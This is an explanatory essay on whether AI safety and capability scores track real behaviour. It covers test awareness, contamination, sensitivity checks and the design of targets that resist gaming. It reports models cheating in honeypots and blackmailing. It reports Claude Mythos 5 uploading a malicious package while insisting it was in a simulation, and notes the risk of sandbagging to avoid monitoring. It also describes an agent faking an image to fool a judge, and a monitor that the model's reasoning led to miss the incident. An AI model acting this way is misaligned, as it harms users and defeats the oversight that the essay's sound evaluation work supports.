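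The explanation seems to be what the models thought the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they mistook the warnings for an attacker's planted instructions and thought the test was about ignoring them. Hsu and Arnesen checked this experimentally and found that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, while telling it the right objective raised its score substantially and telling it the wrong one lowered it substantially. The match between test runs and real tasks was only approximate, and six models from one company are a small sample. Still, the result rules out the assumption that knowing it is being tested always improves a model's score.

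An outside experiment on Anthropic's models found the more familiar effect, in which a model behaves better when told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) placed models in a honeypot where they could cheat, and in half of the comparison added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 even without the line, but its behaviour also depended far more on whether it was told about the test. The work took only a couple of days and used a single environment for this comparison, and peralice calls it very tentative.

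A model can also behave worse because it believes it is being tested. In 2026, a mistake in an outside company's set-up connected several Claude models to the real internet during cybersecurity exercises, although they had been told they had no access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic reported in its assessment that the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. When researchers reran the model from points in the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, it carried on until the evidence was unambiguous.

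When Anthropic rebuilt the situation as a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. That statement is poor evidence that they would stop if the systems were real, because Mythos 5 had made the same statement during the real incident.

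The concern with tests of dangerous capabilities is that a model may deliberately do badly and so stay below a threshold. According to Business Standard, Anthropic's risk report considers that a model might do this on human instructions or on its own initiative, perhaps to face less monitoring afterwards.

Models' awareness of being tested also causes drift. According to Infobae, OpenAI has found that each generation of its models is better at spotting inconsistent tool responses and artificial obstacles, so a newer model may recognise a test that an older one did not.

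### Did the behaviour improve?

Developers dispute that falling rates of misbehaviour are mostly an artefact of training and testing, and some of the gains they report are hard to explain as practice for the test. Kutasov and colleagues found a plausible cause of the blackmail problem. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted of chats without tools, while the tests gave the model tools and left it to act. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the training tasks helped, even though the tools were of no use in those tasks. Documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI systems also helped, though none of the stories targeted the test scenarios. With a large set of such texts, the blackmail rate in one experiment fell from 65% to 19%, and in further experiments the advantage persisted through reinforcement learning.

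The newer models' lower rate in the rebuilt incident, 30% compared with 80%, is similar evidence. Anthropic disclosed the incidents at the end of July, around when it released Opus 5, so practice on that test is unlikely to explain Opus 5's result. The company also tested for biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way lets the task continue. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rates of all Anthropic's production models on an evaluation that the company had kept out of training, and adding more alignment tasks to training reduced the rate further.

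However, Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests for these behaviours to its routine checks. That was the right response, but future models will face those tests throughout development, so a low rate of misbehaviour on them in 2027 will be weaker evidence of good behaviour than the same rate was in 2026.

thezvi finds the evidence for Google's Gemini 4 Argon mixed. The model recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models, and it is unclear how much this affects its results. In one run, it decided against hijacking a compiler because it would otherwise become a famous example of deceptive AI in a research paper. The evaluator can record good behaviour, but the reason the model gave would not apply if it thought nobody was going to write the paper.

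The two explanations for a falling rate do make different predictions:

| Evidence | If the behaviour improved | If only the score improved |
|---|---|---|
| New tests that look unlike the training data | The rate falls there too | The rate stays about the same |
| The same model trained without test-like data | The score stays good | The score gets worse |
| A hint that the situation is a test | Little change | Much better behaviour with the hint |
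| Comparable moments in real use | The rate falls there too | The rate stays about the same |

Fresh tests are the most familiar of these checks, and the next section covers them. Retraining without test-like data is the most direct, but only the developer can do it, and it is expensive for a large model. A developer can run the comparison on a smaller model, as Anthropic did, if it is willing to assume that the result carries over. Adding a hint is cheap enough for outsiders, but a small change in the result does not prove much if the model had already recognised the test without the hint.

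Records of real use come closest to the behaviour a test is meant to measure, but they are hard to interpret because users change what they ask for and nobody labels the failures. OpenAI has begun to track the difference between its test results and real use, which is useful even if the two are imperfectly matched. For example, if a test has overstated misbehaviour by about 20 points for several models in a row and then understates it, something about the test or the models has changed.

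Outsiders can seldom apply any of this to a published score, because they do not know how the developer used the test. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can form their own view. Readers could interpret a single score much better if they knew whether the training data included anything built to resemble the test, whether a reward drew on it, how many checkpoints or datasets the developer compared on it, and how the model did on a test that played no part in training or selection. Kutasov and colleagues disclosed most of this for the blackmail honeypots, so readers can tell that two scores of about 1% meant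 different things.

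## Checking whether the score still tracks the property

Few developers disclose as much about a score as Anthropic did about its blackmail honeypots, so a reviewer usually has to test the score independently. It makes sense to start with the check that takes the fewest resources. Recomputing a score requires only the published results, a fresh test requires access to the model, and comparing a score with real outcomes takes people's time. Other checks require results for dozens of models or several years of records.

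### Recompute the score under other rules

A sensitivity analysis repeats a calculation under every defensible set of rules and reports how often the developer still meets the target.

Suppose a developer promised a score of at least 80 on an index that averages a task-completion score and an honesty score. The task-completion score comes from the earlier example, where it was 87.5%, 84% or 70% depending on the rule for the 20 invalid runs. The developer has also replaced its honesty test, and two reasonable ways of converting the new result to the old scale give 80 and 75.

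| Rule for the invalid runs | Index if honesty is 80 | Index if honesty is 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 83.8 | 81.3 |
| Predict from task length | 82.0 | 79.5 |
| Count them as failures | 75.0 | 72.5 |

Using a geometric mean lowers these figures by at most 0.3 points and moves none of them across 80, so the developer meets its target under 6 of the 12 combinations of rules. This doesn't mean the chance of a pass is 50%, because the rules are not equally plausible and anyone can shift the share by adding near-copies of a favourable rule. Knowing which choice affects the result is more useful. The formula hardly matters here, but the rule for invalid runs can decide the result by itself, so the reviewer should find out why those 20 runs were invalid. Listing the rules before calculating anything also helps.

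A recent product launch shows how to check a score when the data is incomplete. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine that used a fallback model.

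Those nine tasks are 7.4% of the test. Including them in Fable's score would close Astra's 5.5-point lead only if Fable scored about 75 points higher on them than on the other 113 (5.5 ÷ 0.074). Scoring both models on the 113 shared tasks would close it only if Astra had scored about 69 points higher on the nine than its overall average. Neither is likely, so the exclusion probably does not explain the lead, but chance might. If the difference between the two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 35 points, the standard error of the lead over 122 tasks is 3.2 points, and its 95% interval just includes zero.

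When a test's rules change, the ranking of models often changes less than their scores. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that when Epoch AI dealt with errors in 42% of the problems in its mathematics test FrontierMath, scores rose across the board but the order of the models stayed similar. A developer that had promised to act at a certain score would have needed a new threshold, even though a claim to be ahead of a rival would have held up. Growth rates can be even less stable than scores. Changing only the breakpoint moved Anthropic's slope ratio from 1.86 to 4.3.

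Recomputing cannot reveal a fault that every version shares. If the answers to a test have leaked, all twelve results in the example are too high.

### Give the model a fresh test

A fresh test measures the same skill with questions the model has not seen. Suppose a model scores 92% on a known test and 84% on a fresh one, with 500 questions in each. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.92 × 0.08/500 + 0.84 × 0.16/500) = 0.020, or 2 points

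The 8-point gap therefore has a 95% interval of about 4 to 12 points, which makes chance a poor explanation. But the fresh questions may be harder. To find out, the reviewer can give both tests to a control model that finished training before the known test came out.

Suppose the control's score falls from 70% to 65%, while the tested model's falls from 92% to 84%. Subtracting the control's 5-point drop from the model's 8-point drop leaves 3 points that difficulty does not explain. This subtraction understates the gap, because a strong model loses fewer points than a middling one when questions get harder. On the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), the control drops by 0.23. The same drop would take the tested model from 92% to about 90%, which leaves about 6 points unexplained. A control of similar ability would avoid this problem, but there may not be one, since strong models tend to be recent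 enough to have had time to train on any well-known test.

*CoEval* (2026) reports an experiment with a known right answer. The researchers trained a small model to memorise 200 public science questions, then tested it on those and on 100 new ones.

| Model | Public questions | Fresh questions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model after memorising | 100% | 74% | 26 |
| The same model before memorising | 62.5% | 53% | 9.5 |
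| GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 81% | 3.5 |

A reviewer without a control would attribute all 26 points to memorisation, but only about 16 remain when the original small model is used as the control. The memoriser also scored higher than GPT-4o mini on the public test but lower on the fresh one. The two models used as clean comparisons may have had some exposure to the public test in training, since *CoEval* assumes that current models have.

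In the best-known comparison with real models, from 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new school arithmetic problems (GSM1k) to match the popular test GSM8K. Some families of models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of a gap.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeats the idea with MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 known programming tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the altered versions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The comparison has no clean control, so some of the drop of 13 to 16 points may have occurred because the altered tasks are harder.

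The same researchers also found evidence that doesn't depend on a control. One task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't specify how high or low each voice may go. When the researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it stated all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. While solving tasks normally, it stated possible hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. An AI judge counted these cases, so some may be good guesses about what a test would require.

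Their strongest evidence comes from base models, which have had only the first stage of training and tend to continue any text they are given. The researchers showed four of them a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote other questions from the same tests, with their answers, none of which were in its input. It also reproduced a spelling mistake from the original.

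The researchers then rescored every model with the recited questions marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks dropped from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first place among the four models to last. DeepSeek's base model lost only 1.5 points. This is a good way to expose a problem but a poor estimate of skill, because it assumes that the model would have failed every question it could recite. The last column below divides the questions it got right without reciting them by all those it did not recite:

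| Test for ERNIE | Share recited | Original score | Recited questions marked wrong | Score on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% |

ERNIE solved 86% of the arithmetic problems it did not recite, so it can do far better than 17%. But it may have seen those problems in training too, without reciting them in this experiment. Its real ability could therefore be well below 86%, and measuring it would require new problems.

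*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that recent publication alone does not show that a test is free of contamination. For instance, a new question may closely resemble an old one. New questions in a familiar format also will not reveal that a model has learned the format. And if the original test measured the wrong thing, a new version that copies it faithfully will too.

### Compare the score with outcomes

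To find out whether a test measures the right thing, a reviewer has to compare its scores with the result people care about. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) mentioned an early hint that programming tests may miss problems in code. On a small set of real tasks, an AI agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed manual review.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) followed this up on a larger scale. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written to solve problems in SWE-bench Verified, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written ones.

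METR therefore divides every approval rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% gets 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI code that passed the tests. Across all attempts, the approval rate was 24.2 points below the test score. METR also estimated how much faster the test score was rising than the approval rate, and repeated both calculations in several ways:

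| Version of the analysis | Gap in points (standard error) | Extra yearly rise in the test score, in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| No adjustment for the 68% | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that led when released | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| Only the project scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Only the project Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |

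The gap is at least four standard errors wide in every row, but the difference in trend, which METR rightly treats as weak evidence, changes sign. METR's intervals leave out the uncertainty in the 68% figure, which is based on only 47 changes and has a standard error of about 7 points. Even if the true figure were 54%, two standard errors lower, the average gap would still be about 16 points.

Some rejected changes were only untidy, while others did not fix the problem or broke other code. METR stresses that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a rejected change. The result therefore measures how much passing code is ready to use without revision, and does not show that the models were unable to write acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may do better.

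An index can miss real differences in the same way. Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standards it expects of its staff. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two newer models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Neither met Epoch's employee standard on any task.

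Hong and colleagues give another reason why benchmark results differ from performance at work, besides easily graded tasks and training for the test. A benchmark's difficulty often suits comparisons with earlier models better than comparisons with people. The small number of tasks could also explain part of the 17-point lead. The October round used 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If the November round also used 11, and the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% interval for the lead would run from about 0 to 34 points. Fable 5.2 is probably better at Epoch's work, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

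Having an AI model judge the outcomes saves money but is risky. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a design project in which GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model, then used an image generator to make a good-looking picture that passed for a view of it. The center built an AI judge that opens the delivered files and inspects them as a client would, but the center still considers human judges necessary.

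For safety tests, the outcome is harm, which is usually rare and which nobody wants to wait for. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 benchmarks, suggest at least taking account of how often each kind of request occurs:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 15.2% of those for sexual content, about seven times as many. In a collection of real conversations, 0.05% of requests were about self-harm and 5.93% were for sexual content. The formula multiplies these rates, so the model would answer a harmful request about self-harm once in about 90,000 queries and one for sexual content once in about 110, roughly 800 times as often. The figure printed in the review for sexual content is lower, but it does not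 follow from the review's formula. The calculation assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as those in the test. It also leaves out severity, and a single answer about self-harm may do far more damage than one about sexual content. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish degrees of harm.

### Find out what else the score follows

A safety score may rise because models are becoming more capable in general. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues tested many safety benchmarks for this. They collected dozens of models' scores on ordinary capability tests, extracted the single component that best summarised those scores, and correlated it with each safety benchmark. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Scores on other benchmarks, such as tests of social bias, did not rise with capability in this way. The researchers used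 the word "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as progress in safety.

A correlation of 0.8 means that capability accounts for 64% of the variation in the safety score. The score can still be accurate, since a model that knows more may really repeat fewer misconceptions. But a developer could meet a target on the benchmark just by building a more capable model, which it was going to do anyway. Comparing models of similar capability shows whether safety work added anything. Estimating the correlation precisely also requires many models. With only 10, an observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.95.

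A score can also track several properties that share a name. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in HELM Safety, a leaderboard that combines five sets of safety tests. Four of the sets could plausibly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. On three of them, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, so they barely distinguished between models. That left only HarmBench to examine, with a pass rate of 67%.

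HarmBench contains direct harmful requests, harmful requests set inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. If refusal is one trait, a single number for each AI model should predict which items it passes. Stewart and colleagues took the results of 81 AI models on 398 items, hid a fifth of the results, and fitted item response models to the rest, as in Epoch's index. The best version with one ability per AI model gave the hidden results an average probability of about 72% (a geometric mean). A version with a separate ability for each type of request gave them 77% and did better in all five random splits of the data.

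The copyright items stood out most. Ability on them correlated at 0.45 and 0.60 with the other two abilities, which correlated at 0.79 with each other. Stewart and colleagues plausibly suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text. Without those items, two abilities still predicted better than one, but only by about one percentage point. The case for reporting copyright separately is therefore much stronger than the case for splitting up the rest. Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench, so a model that went from passing 40% of those items to 80% would gain 10 points overall without refusing any additional dangerous requests.

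Stewart and colleagues also compared developers. If HarmBench measured only refusal, OpenAI and Anthropic models with equal overall ability should be equally likely to pass each item. The models differed on 13 items, but on only one when the researchers matched them on ability within each type of request. So part of the apparent difference between the companies may come from mixing types of request in one score. This is less certain than the finding about copyright, because matching within a type can also hide real differences between developers, and the comparison had only 21 OpenAI models and 11 from Anthropic. AI judges supplied all the grades, and the researchers counted an item as passed only if the judges gave it a perfect score.

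### Watch for warning signs over time

Some faults in a metric show up only after it has been in use for a while. One sign is a score that rises while scores on related tests do not. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes a similar check, which compares benchmarks to look for scores that became inflated after a test's release. Suppose older models that scored 60% on one mathematics test averaged 55% on a second, while newer models that score 60% on the first average 70% on the second. The newer models may have been trained for the second test, or they may have improved at something that only the second test covers. New questions can help distinguish these explanations.

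An incident that the metric gave no reason to expect is a more serious sign. For example, Anthropic's pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Claude Mythos 5's upload of a malicious package. In September 2026, Anthropic explained that it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

However, the evaluations had shown a small difference between two versions of the model. Anthropic had trained one version with a few tasks that teach a model to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle makes a task impossible. It left these tasks out of the other version, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment, but the difference was within the usual variation between training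 runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it as Mythos 5. The company now considers removing the tasks a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

A difference within normal variation is not evidence that two versions are equally safe. Suppose scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, and one version scores 1 point worse than the other. The standard error of the difference is √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 4.5 points better to 6.5 points worse. The test has therefore not ruled out a substantial decline. Training each version several times would narrow the interval, but this is very expensive for a large model.

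How much an incident should count against a metric depends on what the metric predicted. Suppose a developer concludes from its tests that severe incidents occur at most once in a million runs, and then finds two in 200,000 runs. It should have expected at most 0.2 such incidents. If incidents are independent, the chance of two or more is below 2%, so the estimate was probably wrong. Incidents with a common cause, such as the same faulty set-up, are weaker evidence against it. Most safety scores come with no such prediction, which makes it easy to dismiss any single incident as bad luck.

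As with cheating runs, the number of incidents found depends on how thoroughly the developer searches. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It found a fourth in transcripts that this search had missed, then scanned about 481 million and found no others of similar severity. Its existing offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, in which the model kept describing the environment as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Finding few or no incidents is therefore reassuring only if the developer has shown that its search can find known ones.

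### False alarms and missed faults

A reviewer who runs many checks will sometimes flag a sound metric. If each of 20 independent comparisons has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Requiring a gap of three standard errors instead of two reduces this to about 5%.

But the stricter rule misses more real faults. Suppose a model's true rates are 92% on a known test and 89% on an equally difficult fresh one, and each test has 500 questions. The standard error of the gap between the two scores is 1.9 points, so the ordinary rule detects this 3-point gap only 37% of the time and the stricter rule 8% of the time. The reviewer would need about 1,500 questions in each test to detect it 80% of the time under the ordinary rule.

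Running the checks in two stages works better. The reviewer treats a gap of two standard errors as a reason to write a second, larger fresh test, and concludes that the score is inflated only if that test also shows a gap. With a 5% false-alarm rate at each stage, a sound metric fails both 0.25% of the time, so the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 comparisons is about 5%, the same as under the stricter rule. If the second test has 1,500 questions and the reviewer compares it with an equally large known test, the chance of catching the 3-point gap is about 0.37 × 0.8, or 30%, compared with 8% under the stricter rule.

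Rare misbehaviour is harder to detect. If a model does something dangerous in one run in 10,000, a test with 1,000 runs has only a 10% chance of showing it. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million real tasks. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically report a rate without a confidence interval, so readers who see 0% have to work out that upper limit themselves.

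## Writing a target that is hard to game

Developers have usually based several decisions on a bad metric by the time an incident or a fresh test exposes it. They can prevent many of the faults described so far by deciding, before they score the first model, what the metric is for, what to measure alongside it, and what to do when a test stops being useful or a result is missing. It also matters who holds the tests, because a developer that holds its own has an advantage that careful wording cannot remove.

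### Start from the decision

A target needs one sentence for the property and another for the decision that depends on it. For the property, an evaluator can check "When our coding agent finishes a job, its report is true about what it did and what failed," whereas "Our model is honest" is too broad to test. The decision could be "We will not release an agent that fails to meet this standard." Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what an evaluation measured and what claims that supports. A developer can answer both questions before running the test by writing down what a pass would not show.

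The decision also needs a numerical cutoff, which developers often leave out. Experts who assessed biology work done with Claude Mythos 5.2 estimated that reproducing it without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its second biological threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed with that decision but complained that nobody knows what higher estimate would have changed it.

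### Give each measure a partner

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) concedes that "safer than its predecessor" means only that a model scored better on tests somebody built. According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic points out that a model could do well on a refusal-based test by refusing every question about suicide and self-harm, without supporting a person in crisis or directing them to human help. The company recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones.

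Suppose a test contains 100 requests for dangerous details and 100 messages from people who need support:

| Model | Gives dangerous details | Turns away someone who needs support | Refusals out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 200 |
| Refuses half, at random | 50% | 50% | 100 |
| Usually tells the two apart | 5% | 8% | 103 |
| Answers everything | 100% | 0% | 0 |

A metric that counts refusals ranks the first model highest and barely separates the second from the third. If a model refuses without regard to who is asking, its two error rates add up to 100%, however often it refuses. To meet a limit of 10% on both, a developer therefore has to make the model better at telling the two kinds of message apart, not just more or less willing to refuse.

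To find a partner for a measure, a developer can ask its own staff how they would improve the score in a week without improving the model:

| Measure | Cheapest way to improve it | Partner that would get worse |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty rate | Dodge the question | Share of questions answered directly |
| False claims without a caveat | Add a caveat to everything | Share of true claims with a caveat |
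| Code that passes automatic tests | Write code to suit the tests | Share of a sample that maintainers would accept |
| Low score on a dangerous skill | Allow few attempts and poor tools | Score on a harmless task of similar difficulty with the same set-up |

Pairing fails when one trick improves both measures, as a model that recognises the test can behave well on both halves of it. Short tests can also miss failures, because people often extract harmful information by escalating gradually. Anthropic warns that a model may handle the first message well and respond badly by the fifth. Even without escalation, a model with a 2% chance of a bad response to each message would give at least one in about 10% of five-message conversations (1 − 0.98⁵).

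### Set floors and fix the rules early

Averaging paired measures lets a good result on one offset a bad result on the other, so each measure needs its own minimum (or maximum, for an error rate). A rare but severe failure needs a separate limit.

The developer should then publish its rules for combining results, replacing tests and treating missing results before it has any results. Medicine offers some evidence that this works. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large US trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, after researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 did. Other things also changed around 2000, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

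A developer can also commit to the contents of a secret test in advance by publishing a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. When the test becomes public, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the questions are the original ones.

Each set of rules needs a version number. After any change, the developer should rescore its earlier models under the new rules and publish both sets of results, so it should keep the old models and their answers.

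Sample size determines how strict a limit can be. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written as guidance for a grant programme, suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for simple tests and 100 for complex conversations. Suppose a developer sets a 5% limit on failures and wants a model with exactly that true failure rate to pass less than one time in twenty. With 1,000 items, a model may fail at most 38. With 100 items, it may fail only one, so a model with a true failure rate of 2% would pass 40% of the time.

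The same guidance recommends checking AI graders against human experts and not letting a model grade itself or related models. Grading errors matter more when the limit is low. Suppose a judge catches 90% of false reports but also flags 2% of true ones. If 3% of an agent's reports are false, the judge would measure a rate of 4.6%, and the agent would fail because of the judge's errors.

### A sample specification

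The following specification is for an invented company that sells a coding agent.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Name and date | Work-report honesty, version 1.0. The company publishes it before scoring any agent. |
| Property | The agent's final report is true about what it did, what it checked and what failed. |
| Not covered | Honesty in ordinary conversation, persuasion, and reports on work other than programming. |
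| Decision | The company does not release an agent that breaks any limit below. |
| What the evaluator tests | The exact model, system prompt and tools that customers will get, with a separate run for each mode. |
| Tasks | An outside evaluator draws 1,000 tasks at random from a hidden pool. Half are solvable, and half contain an obstacle that makes success impossible. |
| Limit 1: false reports | At most 38 reports contain a false statement that matters to the user (true rate below 5%). |
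| Limit 2: useless reports | At most 84 reports fail to state the outcome or cast doubt on something true (true rate below 10%). |
| Limit 3: severe cases | No report invents a security check or conceals deleted data (true rate below 0.3%). |
| Limit 4: giving up | The agent solves at least 90% as many solvable tasks as the previous release did on the same tasks. |
| Combining | The agent must meet all four limits. Nobody averages them. |
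| Grading | Two human experts grade each report without knowing which agent wrote it, and a third settles disagreements. |
| Missing results | The evaluator repeats runs that its own equipment spoiled. Any other missing report counts under limits 1 and 2. If more than 20 are missing, there is no result. |
| Repeat runs | The company may have two runs per release, with fresh tasks for the second, and the evaluator publishes both. |
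| Training | The company discloses any training data or reward that resembles the tasks. |
| Changes | Any change to tasks, graders or limits creates a new version. The evaluator rescores the last three agents under both versions. |
| Retired tasks | Used tasks become public after the run, except for 100 anchor tasks that recur in every run. |
| Expiry | Version 1.0 lapses after 18 months unless the evaluator shows that its scores still match a sample of reports from real use. |

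The company has to aim well below these limits. An agent that makes false reports 3% of the time passes limit 1 in about 94% of runs, while an agent with a 4% rate passes in about 41% and an agent with a 5% rate passes in about 4%. A second run raises the 4% agent's chance of passing at least once to 65%, which is why the specification caps the number of runs. Limit 3 is even stricter. An agent with one severe case per 1,000 reports would pass 37% of the time, and an agent with one severe case per 10,000 would pass 90% of the time.

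Limit 4 is there because an agent that gave up on every task and admitted it would satisfy the other three. The agent may still recognise the evaluator's tasks, and programming reports may not resemble the reports that matter most. The comparison with real use partly addresses both weaknesses.

### Why somebody else should draw the tasks

A hidden test prevents a model from memorising the answers. It also gives a developer who cannot tell which skills the test covers a reason to work on all of them, a benefit that Truong, Wang and colleagues examine in *Strategic Evaluation*. In their model, society cares about many tasks. The evaluator and the developer each know about some of them, and the developer may know of tasks that the evaluator has never thought of. The evaluator announces how it will pick tasks, the developer chooses an AI model to maximise its expected score, and then the evaluator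 picks the tasks.

Suppose four skills matter equally and the evaluator can test only two. The developer has limited resources, so the squares of the model's four skill levels can add up to at most 1. If the developer knows which two skills the test covers, it sets those two to 0.71 and the others to 0. The model's test score is then 0.71, but its average over all four skills is 0.35. If the developer thinks any of the four could be tested, it sets each to 0.5, so the test score falls to 0.5 and the average rises to 0.5.

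Truong and colleagues prove that a fixed, published set of tasks cannot guarantee the best outcome for society if it leaves anything out. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random, the developer optimises for whatever it believes the evaluator might test, and the loss to society is at most proportional to the gap between those beliefs and what society needs. The method therefore relies on the developer overestimating how much the evaluator can test.

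That advantage shrinks as the developer sees more tasks. If the evaluator draws k tasks in each of t rounds, from a universe of N possible tasks, the bound on the loss grows in proportion to:

kt ÷ (kt + N)

If each round draws 8 of 400 possible tasks, the bound reaches 17% of its maximum after ten rounds, compared with 44% if each round draws 32. But drawing fewer tasks makes the score noisier. If a model's results have a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the standard error is about 7 points with 8 tasks and 3.5 with 32.

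The evaluator can escape this trade-off by learning which skills it has missed, for instance from incident reports, and adding tasks for them. Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds with 400 tasks built from the answers of 48 AI models to MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. At first, the evaluator knew only tasks that used four of the eight underlying skills. The loss kept growing without corrections, but peaked and then declined with them. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and updated rarely, as many public benchmarks do.

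The developers in these simulations are mathematical models, and real ones may hold beliefs that nobody can measure. The theorem about published tests shows that they can fail, not that every one does. But the model implies that when developers set their own targets, someone else has to write the pool of tasks. A company that writes its own test knows exactly what the test covers, so drawing tasks at random cannot make it uncertain about the skills it needs.

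### Reruns, embedded evaluators and their terms

Outsiders can check a score by rerunning the developer's test with the same settings, which reveals mistakes and scores picked from lucky runs. Rivals can also test each other's models. OpenAI reported that in 2025 it and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Neither kind of test reveals how a developer trained a model or how many versions it compared, but an evaluator embedded in the company may be able to find out.

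Outside testing before a release is often rushed. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model but got four, and had to narrow its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, notes that at least 20 business days are often necessary.

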